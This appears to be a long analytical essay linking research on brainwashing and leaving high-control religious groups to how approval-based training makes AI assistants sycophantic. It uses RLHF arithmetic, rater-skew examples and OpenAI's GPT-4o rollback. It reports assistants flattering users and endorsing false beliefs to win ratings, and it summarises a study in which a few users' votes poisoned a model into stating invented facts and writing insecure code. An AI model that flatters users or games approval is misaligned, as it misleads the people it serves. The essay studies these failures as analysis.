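Edward Hunter, a journalist who worked for the CIA, introduced Western readers to the word "brainwashing", a translation of a Chinese expression. Researchers in the 1950s applied it to Communist attempts to re-educate prisoners. By the 1970s, worried parents and some psychiatrists were using it to explain why young people joined new religions. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, most of them by drinking cyanide, and many people concluded that only mind control could explain it. Barker (1986) points out in *Religious Movements* that not all of them died willingly. Nearly 300 were under seventeen, and several adults were shot as they tried to escape.

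Zablocki (2005) makes the most careful case for the concept of brainwashing and drops almost all of the popular version. Zablocki, a sociologist, applies the word to a process that some groups with a revered leader use on people who already belong. He assumes that people join because the group attracts them, and he does not claim that members lose their free will. In this process, the group first strips away a member's old identity, then gets the member to identify with the group, and finally stages a kind of death and rebirth. Throughout, it alternates between attack and kindness and demands repeated confessions. If the process works, the member becomes a "deployable agent", someone who goes on obeying when nobody is watching.

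This person stays in the group because of what Zablocki calls exit costs, the losses a member expects to suffer by leaving. In principle, one could measure them by the smallest bribe that would get the member to leave. Someone who would leave for $1,000 has low exit costs, and someone who would refuse anything under $1,000,000 has high ones. The theory also predicts that a group will use this process only when it saves more by no longer having to watch its members than it spends on the process.

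Barker's figures count less against this version than against the popular one, because people who went home after a weekend never went through the process. Observers have also seen something like what this version describes. Daytop was a treatment programme, but its interview, haircuts and applause are close to Zablocki's alternation of attack and kindness. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, another work on this side of the dispute, argues that an accepted world view, monitoring by peers and a system of sanctions can together make a person highly obedient to an organisation.

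Opponents answer that the evidence comes from unrepresentative people. Barker notes in a 1986 review that supporters of the theory have seldom studied current members and have relied on former ones, particularly those who had been through "deprogramming", in which someone hired by the family held the member captive until they renounced the group. Deprogrammed members condemn their old groups considerably more than people who left on their own. Richardson adds that the brainwashing story suits nearly everyone involved, because it places all the blame on the group and none on the convert, the parents or society.

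Another objection is that the theory has been stretched to cover ordinary life. Prison camps used force but new religions mostly did not, and according to *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims*, supporters of the theory answered that affection and guilt coerce people even more effectively than force. But families, armies and respectable churches also use affection and guilt. Greil and Rudy therefore hold that the concepts that explain how people learn any new role also explain conversion, without the need for a special psychology.

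*Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) lends some support to both sides. Galanti, an anthropologist, attended a three-day Unification Church workshop in California under an assumed identity, expecting to see brainwashing. She saw none, but was struck by how strongly the members' subtler methods had influenced her.

Kent and Lindquist (2019), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, explain why the argument over brainwashing has gone on so long. Some writers use the word for a state of mind and others for a programme that an organisation runs, so they are often arguing about different things. Scholars on both sides have also testified in court, and some have accepted help or hospitality from the groups they study. Barker attended conferences sponsored by the Unification Church and defended other scholars who did so, although she insisted on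 independent funding for her research. Kent took part in one of the exchanges that the article reviews. Zablocki's reply to his main critic, Dick Anthony, breaks the critique into 98 propositions and finds that none is a correct and relevant objection, but this is weak evidence because Zablocki was judging his own opponent.

The figures rule out a technique that recruits people irresistibly, and few serious scholars now defend one. Zablocki's narrower claim is still open. In his 2005 article, he offers twelve testable hypotheses and says plainly that he is not trying to prove that brainwashing happens. The hard part of testing them would be distinguishing a fear that the group has instilled from a realistic one. In *Grieving the Living*, a study of former Jehovah's Witnesses, people describe being shunned and losing their families after they left. A member who dreads that will find it hard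 to leave, and may be judging the situation quite accurately.

### Keeping or regaining an independent view

Researchers have studied leaving much less than joining. Collins interviewed fifteen former fundamentalists and found that they had usually left in stages. First something made them doubt, and then they broke small rules in secret. For a while they passed as believers while living partly by other standards. Eventually they left openly, though many still felt a loss.

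The doubts often began with something minor from outside. One woman, whose mother had banned the Smurfs because they looked like demons, started listening to the oldies station when she got to drive a car at sixteen. All fifteen said that college had exposed them to other views, even when the college was Christian. A group that screens out every critic can still be contradicted by its own behaviour, and other doubts began inside the group, when parents divorced or a pastor protected an abuser. Janet Jacobs, whose 1989 book Collins cites, likewise found that people often left groups with a charismatic leader because their relationship with the leader had soured.

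Collins recruited in a college town and interviewed nobody who had stayed, so the thesis can't show that college or forbidden music makes people leave. Plenty of believers go to college and keep their faith. But both the interviews and Galanter's workshop results suggest that regular contact with life outside the group makes it easier to say no to the group.

Trying to force people out of a group often backfires. Barker found that members whose parents had them kidnapped for deprogramming frequently went back to the group more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. They had lost a relationship outside the group that might have helped them later, and most would probably have left anyway.

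She had more success as a go-between. Parents and children who could no longer talk to each other could often begin again with the help of somebody who understood both sides and had no emotional stake in the outcome. Her evidence is her own experience, and she is hardly a neutral judge of the approach, since she went on to found Inform, an organisation that provides information about minority religions. While living in the Unification Church's centres, she also found that members would discuss things with her that they could hardly discuss with anyone else. They regarded outsiders as satanic, and a fellow member might feel obliged to report their doubts.

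## Why does training on approval favour agreement?

The sociologists who watched people convert never measured the effect of praise on its own. Researchers can come closer with AI assistants by showing people an agreeing and a disagreeing reply to the same message and recording which one they like. These preferences have direct consequences because developers train assistants on ratings of this kind.

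### How people rate agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, then measured how well each feature predicted the reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, though no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

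The team also used 266 common misconceptions to test whether the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred agreement to truth. It preferred a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the endorsement, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no details. The model usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers were judging somebody else's mistake, so they had no pride at stake. They also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

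In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested people who did have something at stake. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either took their side or disapproved of their actions. In the other two, about 1,600 people read a single reply after imagining themselves in a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source 6 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions.

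These ratings were a poor measure of the advice's quality. After the live chats, people whose model had agreed with them felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Participants often called the agreeing models "objective" or "fair". People gave higher ratings overall when told that a human had written the reply, but they still preferred agreement.

The experiments have two important limits. Each participant encountered a model only once and reported whether they intended to return, not whether they did. Cheng and colleagues also compared agreement only with disapproval, because participants tended to read neutral replies as quiet support. Some of the difference may therefore come from people's dislike of being told off.

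Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that they might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Where beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was flattering validation of something the user already thought, and outright invention was rare. Severe risks to beliefs appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average in conversations with the potential to distort their judgment. This is a correlation, and these conversations differ from the rest in many ways, including subject matter.

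The best evidence on the other side comes from Meta. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and so they graded whether each user's claim deserved agreement. They examined three large collections of human preferences:

- In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma's team had used, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points.
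- In Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote between two replies to their own questions, the gap was 8.6 points.
- In Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries, it was 1.5 points.

Ties were the most common result in all three, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. Much of the apparent preference for flattery in such data may therefore be a preference for correct answers.

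The results differ for moral and personal claims that the graders considered invalid. For these, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like Cheng's participants, since they judge answers to their own questions. This is a plausible reason for the larger gap in Chatbot Arena, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

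If most users in a collection are right, the reply that agrees with the user will often be preferred because it is accurate, and a model trained on the results may learn that agreement itself is rewarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the three collections to check it.

### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a preference for agreement in the ratings makes the trained policy more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure of training a policy against a reward model.)

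In the standard method, the difference in reward between two replies reflects how often people choose one over the other. If the rewards are equal, people choose each reply half the time. If one reply's reward is one unit higher, people choose it about 73% of the time.

If training strikes the best possible balance between this reward and the penalty for leaving the reference policy, the new policy is

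π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the prompt and y is one possible reply to it.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference policy gives that reply, and π(y | x) is its probability after training.
- r(x, y) is the reward for the reply.
- β (beta) is the optimisation pressure.
- exp is the exponential function, which turns the reward into a multiplier. With β at 0.5, one extra unit of reward multiplies a reply's weight by 1.65, and two extra units multiply it by 2.72.
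- Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the replies add up to one.

Nothing in the formula refers to agreement. Training makes a policy more agreeable only if agreeing replies happen to get the larger multipliers. To state this exactly, let A be 1 when a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 when it doesn't. Then

change in the probability of agreement = Cov(A, exp(β × r)) ÷ Z

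Cov is the covariance over the reference policy's replies. It is positive when agreeing replies tend to have larger multipliers than correcting replies, and agreement rises exactly when it is positive.

Under weak pressure, agreement increases if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, the average can mislead, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the few replies with the highest rewards. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing reply earns 1 unit. Of its corrections, 99% earn nothing and 1% are so well put that they earn 10. Agreement has the higher average reward, and under weak pressure, at a beta of 0.1, its share rises to 32%. Under stronger pressure, at a beta of 0.5, the rare excellent corrections carry enough weight to reduce agreement to 22%.

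The size of the change also depends on how consistently the model already agreed or disagreed. The covariance contains the factor p × (1 − p), where p is the reference policy's probability of agreeing. This factor is 0.21 when p is 30% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. A model that almost always corrects a false belief, whatever the user seems to think, will therefore hardly change in a single update, because it produces very few agreeing replies for training to reward.

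On this account, optimisation strengthens a preference for agreement that is already in the reward, so Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

### Tests of the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times as large as the smallest.

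On the other 60 to 70% of prompts, the correction earned the higher reward, so training could make a model less sycophantic there. Whether a model becomes more or less sycophantic overall also depends on the size of each gap in reward and on how often the model already agrees. The 30 to 40% figure may be a little high. The model was told to support the user in one set of replies and to put accuracy first in the other, and the reward models may have scored the first set higher for its encouraging tone as well as its content.

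The next test increased the optimisation pressure through best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. A larger N acts like a larger beta. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on those where it had favoured correction. This result is partly built into the test, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the replies. But the replies it chose from came from a different model than the replies used for sorting, so its preference at least carried over from one model's writing to another's. A model was also more sycophantic after ordinary reinforcement learning than before.

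Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked the change during training. They took 20 values that sound desirable, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write a grading guide for each without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony still rewarded replies that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well with an AI judge that followed the guide, and another copy to score well with a judge that rewarded the opposite value.

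After 10 training steps, the first group of copies wrongly agreed with users 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps and 2.95 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to produce it. Of twenty values picked at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it. Still, the result fits the formula's prediction that a slight preference in the reward grows into a larger difference in behaviour.

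The older results from Sharma and colleagues are more mixed. Best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback became more biased toward work the user liked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before that training began, so human ratings can't be the only source.

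In a harder test, the team instructed a model to be sycophantic and had the reward model pick the best of 4,096 replies on the most difficult misconceptions. About 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the picks came from an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The reward model favoured accuracy somewhat, but far too weakly to remove the sycophancy.

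### The supplement example over several updates

The following figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published result. Suppose the assistant endorses the migraine supplement in 30% of its replies to a question, endorsing it adds one unit of reward, and beta is 0.5.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. One update multiplies the odds by exp(0.5), or 1.65, which gives 0.71, a 41% chance. The odds grow by the same factor with every further update if each one takes the latest model as its reference policy, but the chance stays at 41% if every update uses the original release as its reference.

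| Updates | Moving reference, starting at 30% | Moving reference, starting at 1% | Fixed reference, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% | 41% |
| 2 | 54% | 2.7% | 41% |
| 3 | 66% | 4.3% | 41% |
| 4 | 76% | 6.9% | 41% |
| 5 | 84% | 11% | 41% |

With a fixed reference, the assistant can go beyond 41% only if the reward gap or the pressure increases, but a moving reference lets it do so under ordinary pressure if the updates continue. Starting with a confident assistant delays the change but doesn't prevent it. The assistant that begins at 1% barely changes at first, but after ten updates it endorses the supplement 60% of the time.

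A gap of one unit is large, though. Leaving out ties, the preferred reply in HH-RLHF was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of roughly a third of a unit. With that gap, the 30% case would reach 34% after one update and 51% after five. These figures are only a rough guide, because the 59% covers claims of every kind, including true ones.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves something very similar for models that learn from their own outputs after users have picked the ones they like. Its main example is image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures and lets the user choose one to enlarge. If users choose from a very large number of options, several rounds of retraining on the chosen outputs have the same effect as one round of preference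 training with the pressure multiplied by the number of rounds. For example, five rounds at a pressure (beta) of 0.5 are equivalent to one at 2.5. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the model eventually produces only the kinds of output that score highest.

Ferbach and colleagues also show that the model stays within a limited distance of its starting point if each round of training mixes in data from the original source. By their formula, if half of each round's data came from the original release, endorsement of the supplement would level off at about 42%, however many rounds followed.

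### What the formula leaves out

The arithmetic assumes that raters give agreement one extra unit of reward and accuracy none. Sharma and colleagues found that real raters do reward accuracy, so the result depends on the difference between the two rewards. Repeated updates compound good preferences as readily as bad ones. If raters valued a sound correction at 1.5 units, agreement would earn half a unit less, and its share would fall from 30% to 25% after one update. It would fall to 11% after five updates if the reference moved with each one.

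The formula assumes a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, and neither exists in practice. A reward model trained on limited data scores some responses too highly, and optimisation pushes the policy towards those responses.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied how a small language model exploits errors in its reward model over four rounds of training, with a larger reward model standing in for the human raters. Exploitation tended to lessen from round to round as new comparisons corrected the errors, but did not disappear. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early mistakes.

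This supports a fixed starting point for a different reason than the arithmetic does. But Wolf and colleagues measured success by the simulated rater's own taste, so their experiment can't show what happens when that taste is the problem. More comparisons would help a reward model predict more accurately what raters like, including any fondness for being agreed with.

The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Rewarding agreement about the supplement might therefore make the assistant more agreeable about other remedies, or training it to correct other medical errors might help keep its answer about the supplement accurate. We can't tell from the formula which would happen.

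The example keeps the reward gap at one unit through every update, but in a live system, users' reactions and the mix of people who react both change as the assistant changes. A gap of one unit also means that raters prefer the agreeing reply in about 73% of comparisons. Only fifty users in a thousand believe in the supplement, so that rate is hard to reach unless those fifty supply far more than their share of the ratings.

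## How do the most enthusiastic users come to count for most?

Nobody has to rate an assistant's replies. The people who do rate them choose themselves, and some do it far more often than others. A group's feedback weight is its share of the total learning signal. For ratings, it takes two steps to work out:

ratings from a group = share of users × messages per user × fraction of replies rated

feedback weight = ratings from that group ÷ ratings from all groups

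Suppose the fifty believers in the supplement example each send five times as many messages as any other user and rate 20% of the replies they get, while the other 950 users rate 2%. If each of the other users sends one message, the believers send 250 messages and rate 50 replies, while the others send 950 and rate 19. So 5% of the users supply 72% of the ratings. If believers always favour the endorsement and everyone else always favours the correction, about 72% of the ratings favour the endorsement, which corresponds almost exactly to the reward gap of one unit in the earlier calculation.

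If the believers tell their friends and their community grows to a hundred of the thousand users, the community's figure is 0.10 × 5 × 0.20 = 0.100 and everyone else's is 0.90 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.018, so the community supplies 85% of the ratings. Neither habit is extraordinary, but together they mean that one believer supplies as many ratings as fifty other users.

The formula assumes that the developer counts every rating equally. It also leaves out the judgments of paid raters, which developers often mix with user ratings, so the believers' share of all the feedback the assistant learns from may be smaller than the formula gives.

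### Who rates replies

Real users seem to rate even fewer replies than the 2% in the example. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google, and found that they pressed a thumbs button on about 0.6% of turns. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can hold a finger on a reply to give it a heart, and about 0.1% of messages receive one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). When most people rate almost nothing, a small group can supply most of the ratings without rating very much. If the 900 other users in the example rated 0.6% of replies, the hundred believers would supply 95% of the ratings.

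These averages don't show how unevenly users rate. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a website where visitors vote on computer-generated 3D objects. By May 2025, 8,096 voters had cast 123,243 votes. The median voter cast 8, and only 3.7% cast more than 50. *3D Arena* takes this as a sign of broad participation, but based on the published figures, that 3.7% must have cast at least 12% of the votes and could have cast up to about two-thirds.

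User activity is often very uneven. On Gowalla, a service where people checked in at places they visited, the more active half of users supplied about 80% of the interactions, according to *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025). The supplement example makes a fairly mild assumption by comparison, with the more active half sending 64% of the messages. The tenfold difference in how often people rate is a guess.

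People who rate may also use an assistant for different things than people who don't. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) looked at about 6,000 heavy users and found that most of them seldom or never showed a given sign of emotional use, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. If hearts come mainly from people like those few, which neither study checked, a reward model trained on hearts learns the preferences of a small minority. Because hearts were so rare, Meta's team also raised their share of the reward model's training examples from 0.1% to 10%.

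The mix of people who rate conversations can change over time. *Who's in Charge?* also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. Over that period, a growing share had the potential to distort a user's judgment, and a growing share showed signs that the user was vulnerable. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to rate it. Models may also have made fewer plain mistakes, so that users sent fewer complaints about them and emotional conversations made up more of the rated sample. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

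### How noisy the ratings are

Praise is an unreliable guide to quality. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared prompts that led to praise with randomly chosen prompts in two large collections of chats. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both. Reading through them, the researchers found users thanking the model for not refusing improper requests, and some using praise to coax it into harmful tasks. But in WildChat, the collection closer to everyday use, praise also tended to follow the best-written prompts, so some of it probably rewarded good answers to hard questions.

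Criticism is more useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise replies that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it did not, compared with 53% and 26% for the smaller model. However, an AI model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Many of the others reflected personal taste or circumstances, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A developer who trained a shared model on all the complaints would impose some users' preferences on everyone.

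Random errors in ratings would largely cancel out in a big enough sample, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency leans in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Careless voting could produce such a bias. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public website for comparing chatbots, warns that some visitors may vote based on length or tone without reading both replies carefully. More votes from the same people would not remove this bias.

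### Organised rating

If the believers in the example had agreed on a plan, far fewer of them could have had the same effect. Ten members who rated every reply they received would supply 72% of the ratings, about the same share as fifty who rated only when they felt like it.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one user might be enough to change what a model tells everyone. They simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on replies. After the next round of training, a few hundred of these interactions could make a small language model state invented facts, repeat false financial news or write insecure code for all its users. The model's general abilities barely changed, so a developer who checked only its usual test scores would have missed the problem.

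In their main experiments, Hillel and colleagues gave this user a feedback weight of about 10%, far more than one person would have in a popular assistant, and they did not retrain a commercial product. But they cite research on sabotaged training data in which the number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the data. If that holds for ratings too, a large user base offers less protection than the feedback-weight formula suggests.

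*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that hostile ratings could tilt a reward model toward particular demographic groups, political bodies or unscientific views. The supplement community could do the same without any hostility. A member might ask the others to give a thumbs-up whenever the assistant is fair about the supplement, and they would think they were helping people with migraine. Their ratings would look much like ordinary enthusiasm.

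### When dissatisfied users leave

People who keep getting answers they dislike may stop using an assistant, and its next round of training then draws on those who stayed. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out what this does to a system that a developer trains again and again. In their model, each group of users changes in size from one round to the next:

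users next round = users now × fraction who stay + new users

The fraction of a group's users who stay falls as the system makes more errors for that group. The developer then retrains the system to minimise its average error for whoever is left. In one simulation, two groups started equal in size and the system served them equally well. By chance, one group became slightly smaller. Retraining then favoured the larger group a little, which drove more of the smaller group away. After 500 rounds, nearly all the data came from a single group.

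Hashimoto and colleagues also asked paid volunteers to copy out tweets using an autocomplete system. Among those typing tweets in African-American English, the minority dialect in this test, about 70% said they would keep using a system trained the ordinary way. The share rose to 85% with a training method that gives extra weight to the worst-served users. The researchers then simulated users leaving, since running a live service would have cost too much.

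Similar loops can arise in recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping and video sites. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated platform where people stay only if they have a strong interest in what the system offers, so the active users become less and less representative.

Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, treat groups of users as species that compete for accurate predictions. If the developer never updates the system, the group it serves best at the start eventually dominates the user base. Average accuracy rises even though the system hasn't changed, because the people it serves badly drop out of the average. If the developer retrains the system with unlimited data and computing power, one group still tends to dominate. With limited data and computing power, as in real systems, several groups can sometimes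 coexist.

In the supplement example, suppose that 95% of believers and 85% of other users stay each month, and nobody new joins. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for one round of training. Beta is again 0.5, so each unit of reward gap multiplies the odds of an endorsement by 1.65. The reference policy is the original release, which endorses the supplement 30% of the time.

| Month | Believers | Others | Believers' share of users | Believers' share of ratings | Chance of endorsement after training |
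|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% | 85% | 50% |
| 6 | 74 | 339 | 18% | 92% | 59% |
| 12 | 54 | 128 | 30% | 95% | 66% |

After a year, nearly half of the believers have left too, but those who remain make up 30% of users and supply 95% of the ratings. With a constant reward gap, a fixed reference policy stopped the assistant's answers from changing further after the first update. Here the gap grows from 1.7 units to 3.0 because fewer ratings favour the correction, so the answers keep changing as critics leave, even with a fixed reference.

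The retention figures in the example are invented, and the gap between them is probably too wide. Han and colleagues found that when users gave hearts to an extra ten percentage points of replies on their first day, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. In the example, a believer's odds of staying for another month are more than three times those of other users. If they were only 8% higher, believers would grow from 10% to 11% of users over the year. Nearly all of their influence would then come from how much they write and rate, rather than from other people leaving.

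The loop could also run the other way. At release, the assistant tells the believers that the evidence is against them, so they have more reason to leave than anyone else. Retention favors them only if they stay for other reasons until the assistant begins to agree with them. Most other users hardly think about the supplement and would not leave over it. The loop is more likely when a change affects many conversations, as a general habit of flattery would.

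### How losing critics resembles encapsulation

The result resembles encapsulation at Daytop, the drug-treatment community. The assistant corresponds to the newcomer, the believers to the other residents, and the other users to the family and old friends who might have objected.

Daytop stopped newcomers' visits, calls and letters, then surrounded them with residents who rewarded the right behaviour and corrected the wrong kind. The assistant ends up in a similar position, though nobody shuts its critics out. Some critics leave and many more never rated anything, while the believers write and rate more than anyone else. As with the Daytop newcomer, nearly all the approval and correction it gets comes from one side. The closest match among the religious groups is the Church of the Sun, where converts lacked close outside ties without anybody having arranged it.

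The assistant's case is worse in one respect, because the ratings no longer include the views of people who have stopped giving them, whereas a Daytop resident still remembered his parents and could imagine what they would say. A developer who looks only at ratings sees approval rise. In the supplement example, the share of ratings in favour of the endorsement rises from 85% to 95%, although no user changes their mind.

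The retention loop is easier to repair than Daytop in another respect. Daytop taught parents and residents to dismiss each other's complaints, so contact alone might not have helped. The retention loop doesn't teach the assistant to discount critics. If critics do submit ratings, those ratings count as much as anyone else's, and a developer can ask for them.

### What stops or slows the loop

Many dissatisfied users complain before they leave, or instead of leaving. In the Google study, about 7% of the developers' turns were negative in tone and 1% were positive. *DRIFT* (2025) also finds plenty of dissatisfaction and little clear praise in real conversations more generally, and proposes a training method based on the complaints. In the supplement example, the 900 other users would give as many ratings as the believers if they rated 11% of replies instead of 2%. After a year of departures,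 those who remained would have to rate 42%, so complaints help most early on.

The training data also has to record users' dissatisfaction. Meta's reward model was trained only on whether a reply had received a heart, so a reply that annoyed someone counted the same as one that drew no reaction. Users' written messages may give some warning that they will leave. Nam and colleagues found that developers who stopped using the Google assistant tended to write more negatively beforehand, although the correlation was weak, at 0.15.

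New users slow the loop but may not undo it. Suppose that 100 people join each month and ten of them are believers. With the retention rates in the table, the numbers settle at 200 believers and 600 others. Believers are then 25% of users but still supply 94% of the ratings. Their share would be higher if satisfied users invited like-minded friends, which Saig and Rosenfeld suggest as one way well-served groups grow.

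Some people can't leave, for instance because their employer chose the assistant. If everybody has to stay, the believers remain at 10% of users and the loop never starts. But the believers still supply 85% of the ratings, because rating the assistant is optional even for people who have to use it.

Enthusiasts may also become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes comparing pairs of unchanged models. For the same pair, the share of votes rating both replies as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and individual voters also became harsher. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. By analogy, the believers might give fewer thumbs-up over time and still prefer the endorsement to the correction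 whenever they compared the two.

Developers can also account for users leaving when they decide how to train. In simulations, *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025) found that a platform did better when it considered who would stay than when it maximised immediate satisfaction, though the simulations assumed that the platform knew how users would respond. Hashimoto and colleagues kept both groups in their simulation by giving extra weight to the worst-served users. They warn that this method can't easily distinguish a neglected minority from a group that an adversary has created. In the supplement example, the method might even start the drift, because the believers are the least satisfied users at release.

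## What happened when products were trained on their users' reactions?

The figures in the supplement example are invented, but OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each reported unwanted behaviour after training a real product on its users' reactions.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode. The new version flattered people. Worse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

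OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, helpful or safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

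The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. Changes that seem fine separately can still cause problems when combined. Suppose the existing rewards score a frank reply one unit higher than a flattering one. If adding the thumbs ratings cuts that lead by 0.6, the frank reply still leads by 0.4, and the same is true of any other single change that cuts it by 0.6. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 and training starts to make flattery more common, as the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues implies.

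OpenAI published its explanation only a week after the release and called it an early assessment. OpenAI did not give the weight of the thumbs reward in either statement, or compare the update with a version trained without it. It is also unclear how new the signal was. In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in the longer account it called the reward an addition. Both could be true if earlier ratings had influenced training less directly.

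Before the release, the model's results generally looked good on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts to measure things like mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although the company's written rules for its models discourage it and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance.

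OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more worried about the change in tone. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and released the model.

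OpenAI later said this was the wrong call. The A/B test was a weak check because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn them. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on such a test.

Over the next two days, OpenAI watched how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was complete about five days after the first release.

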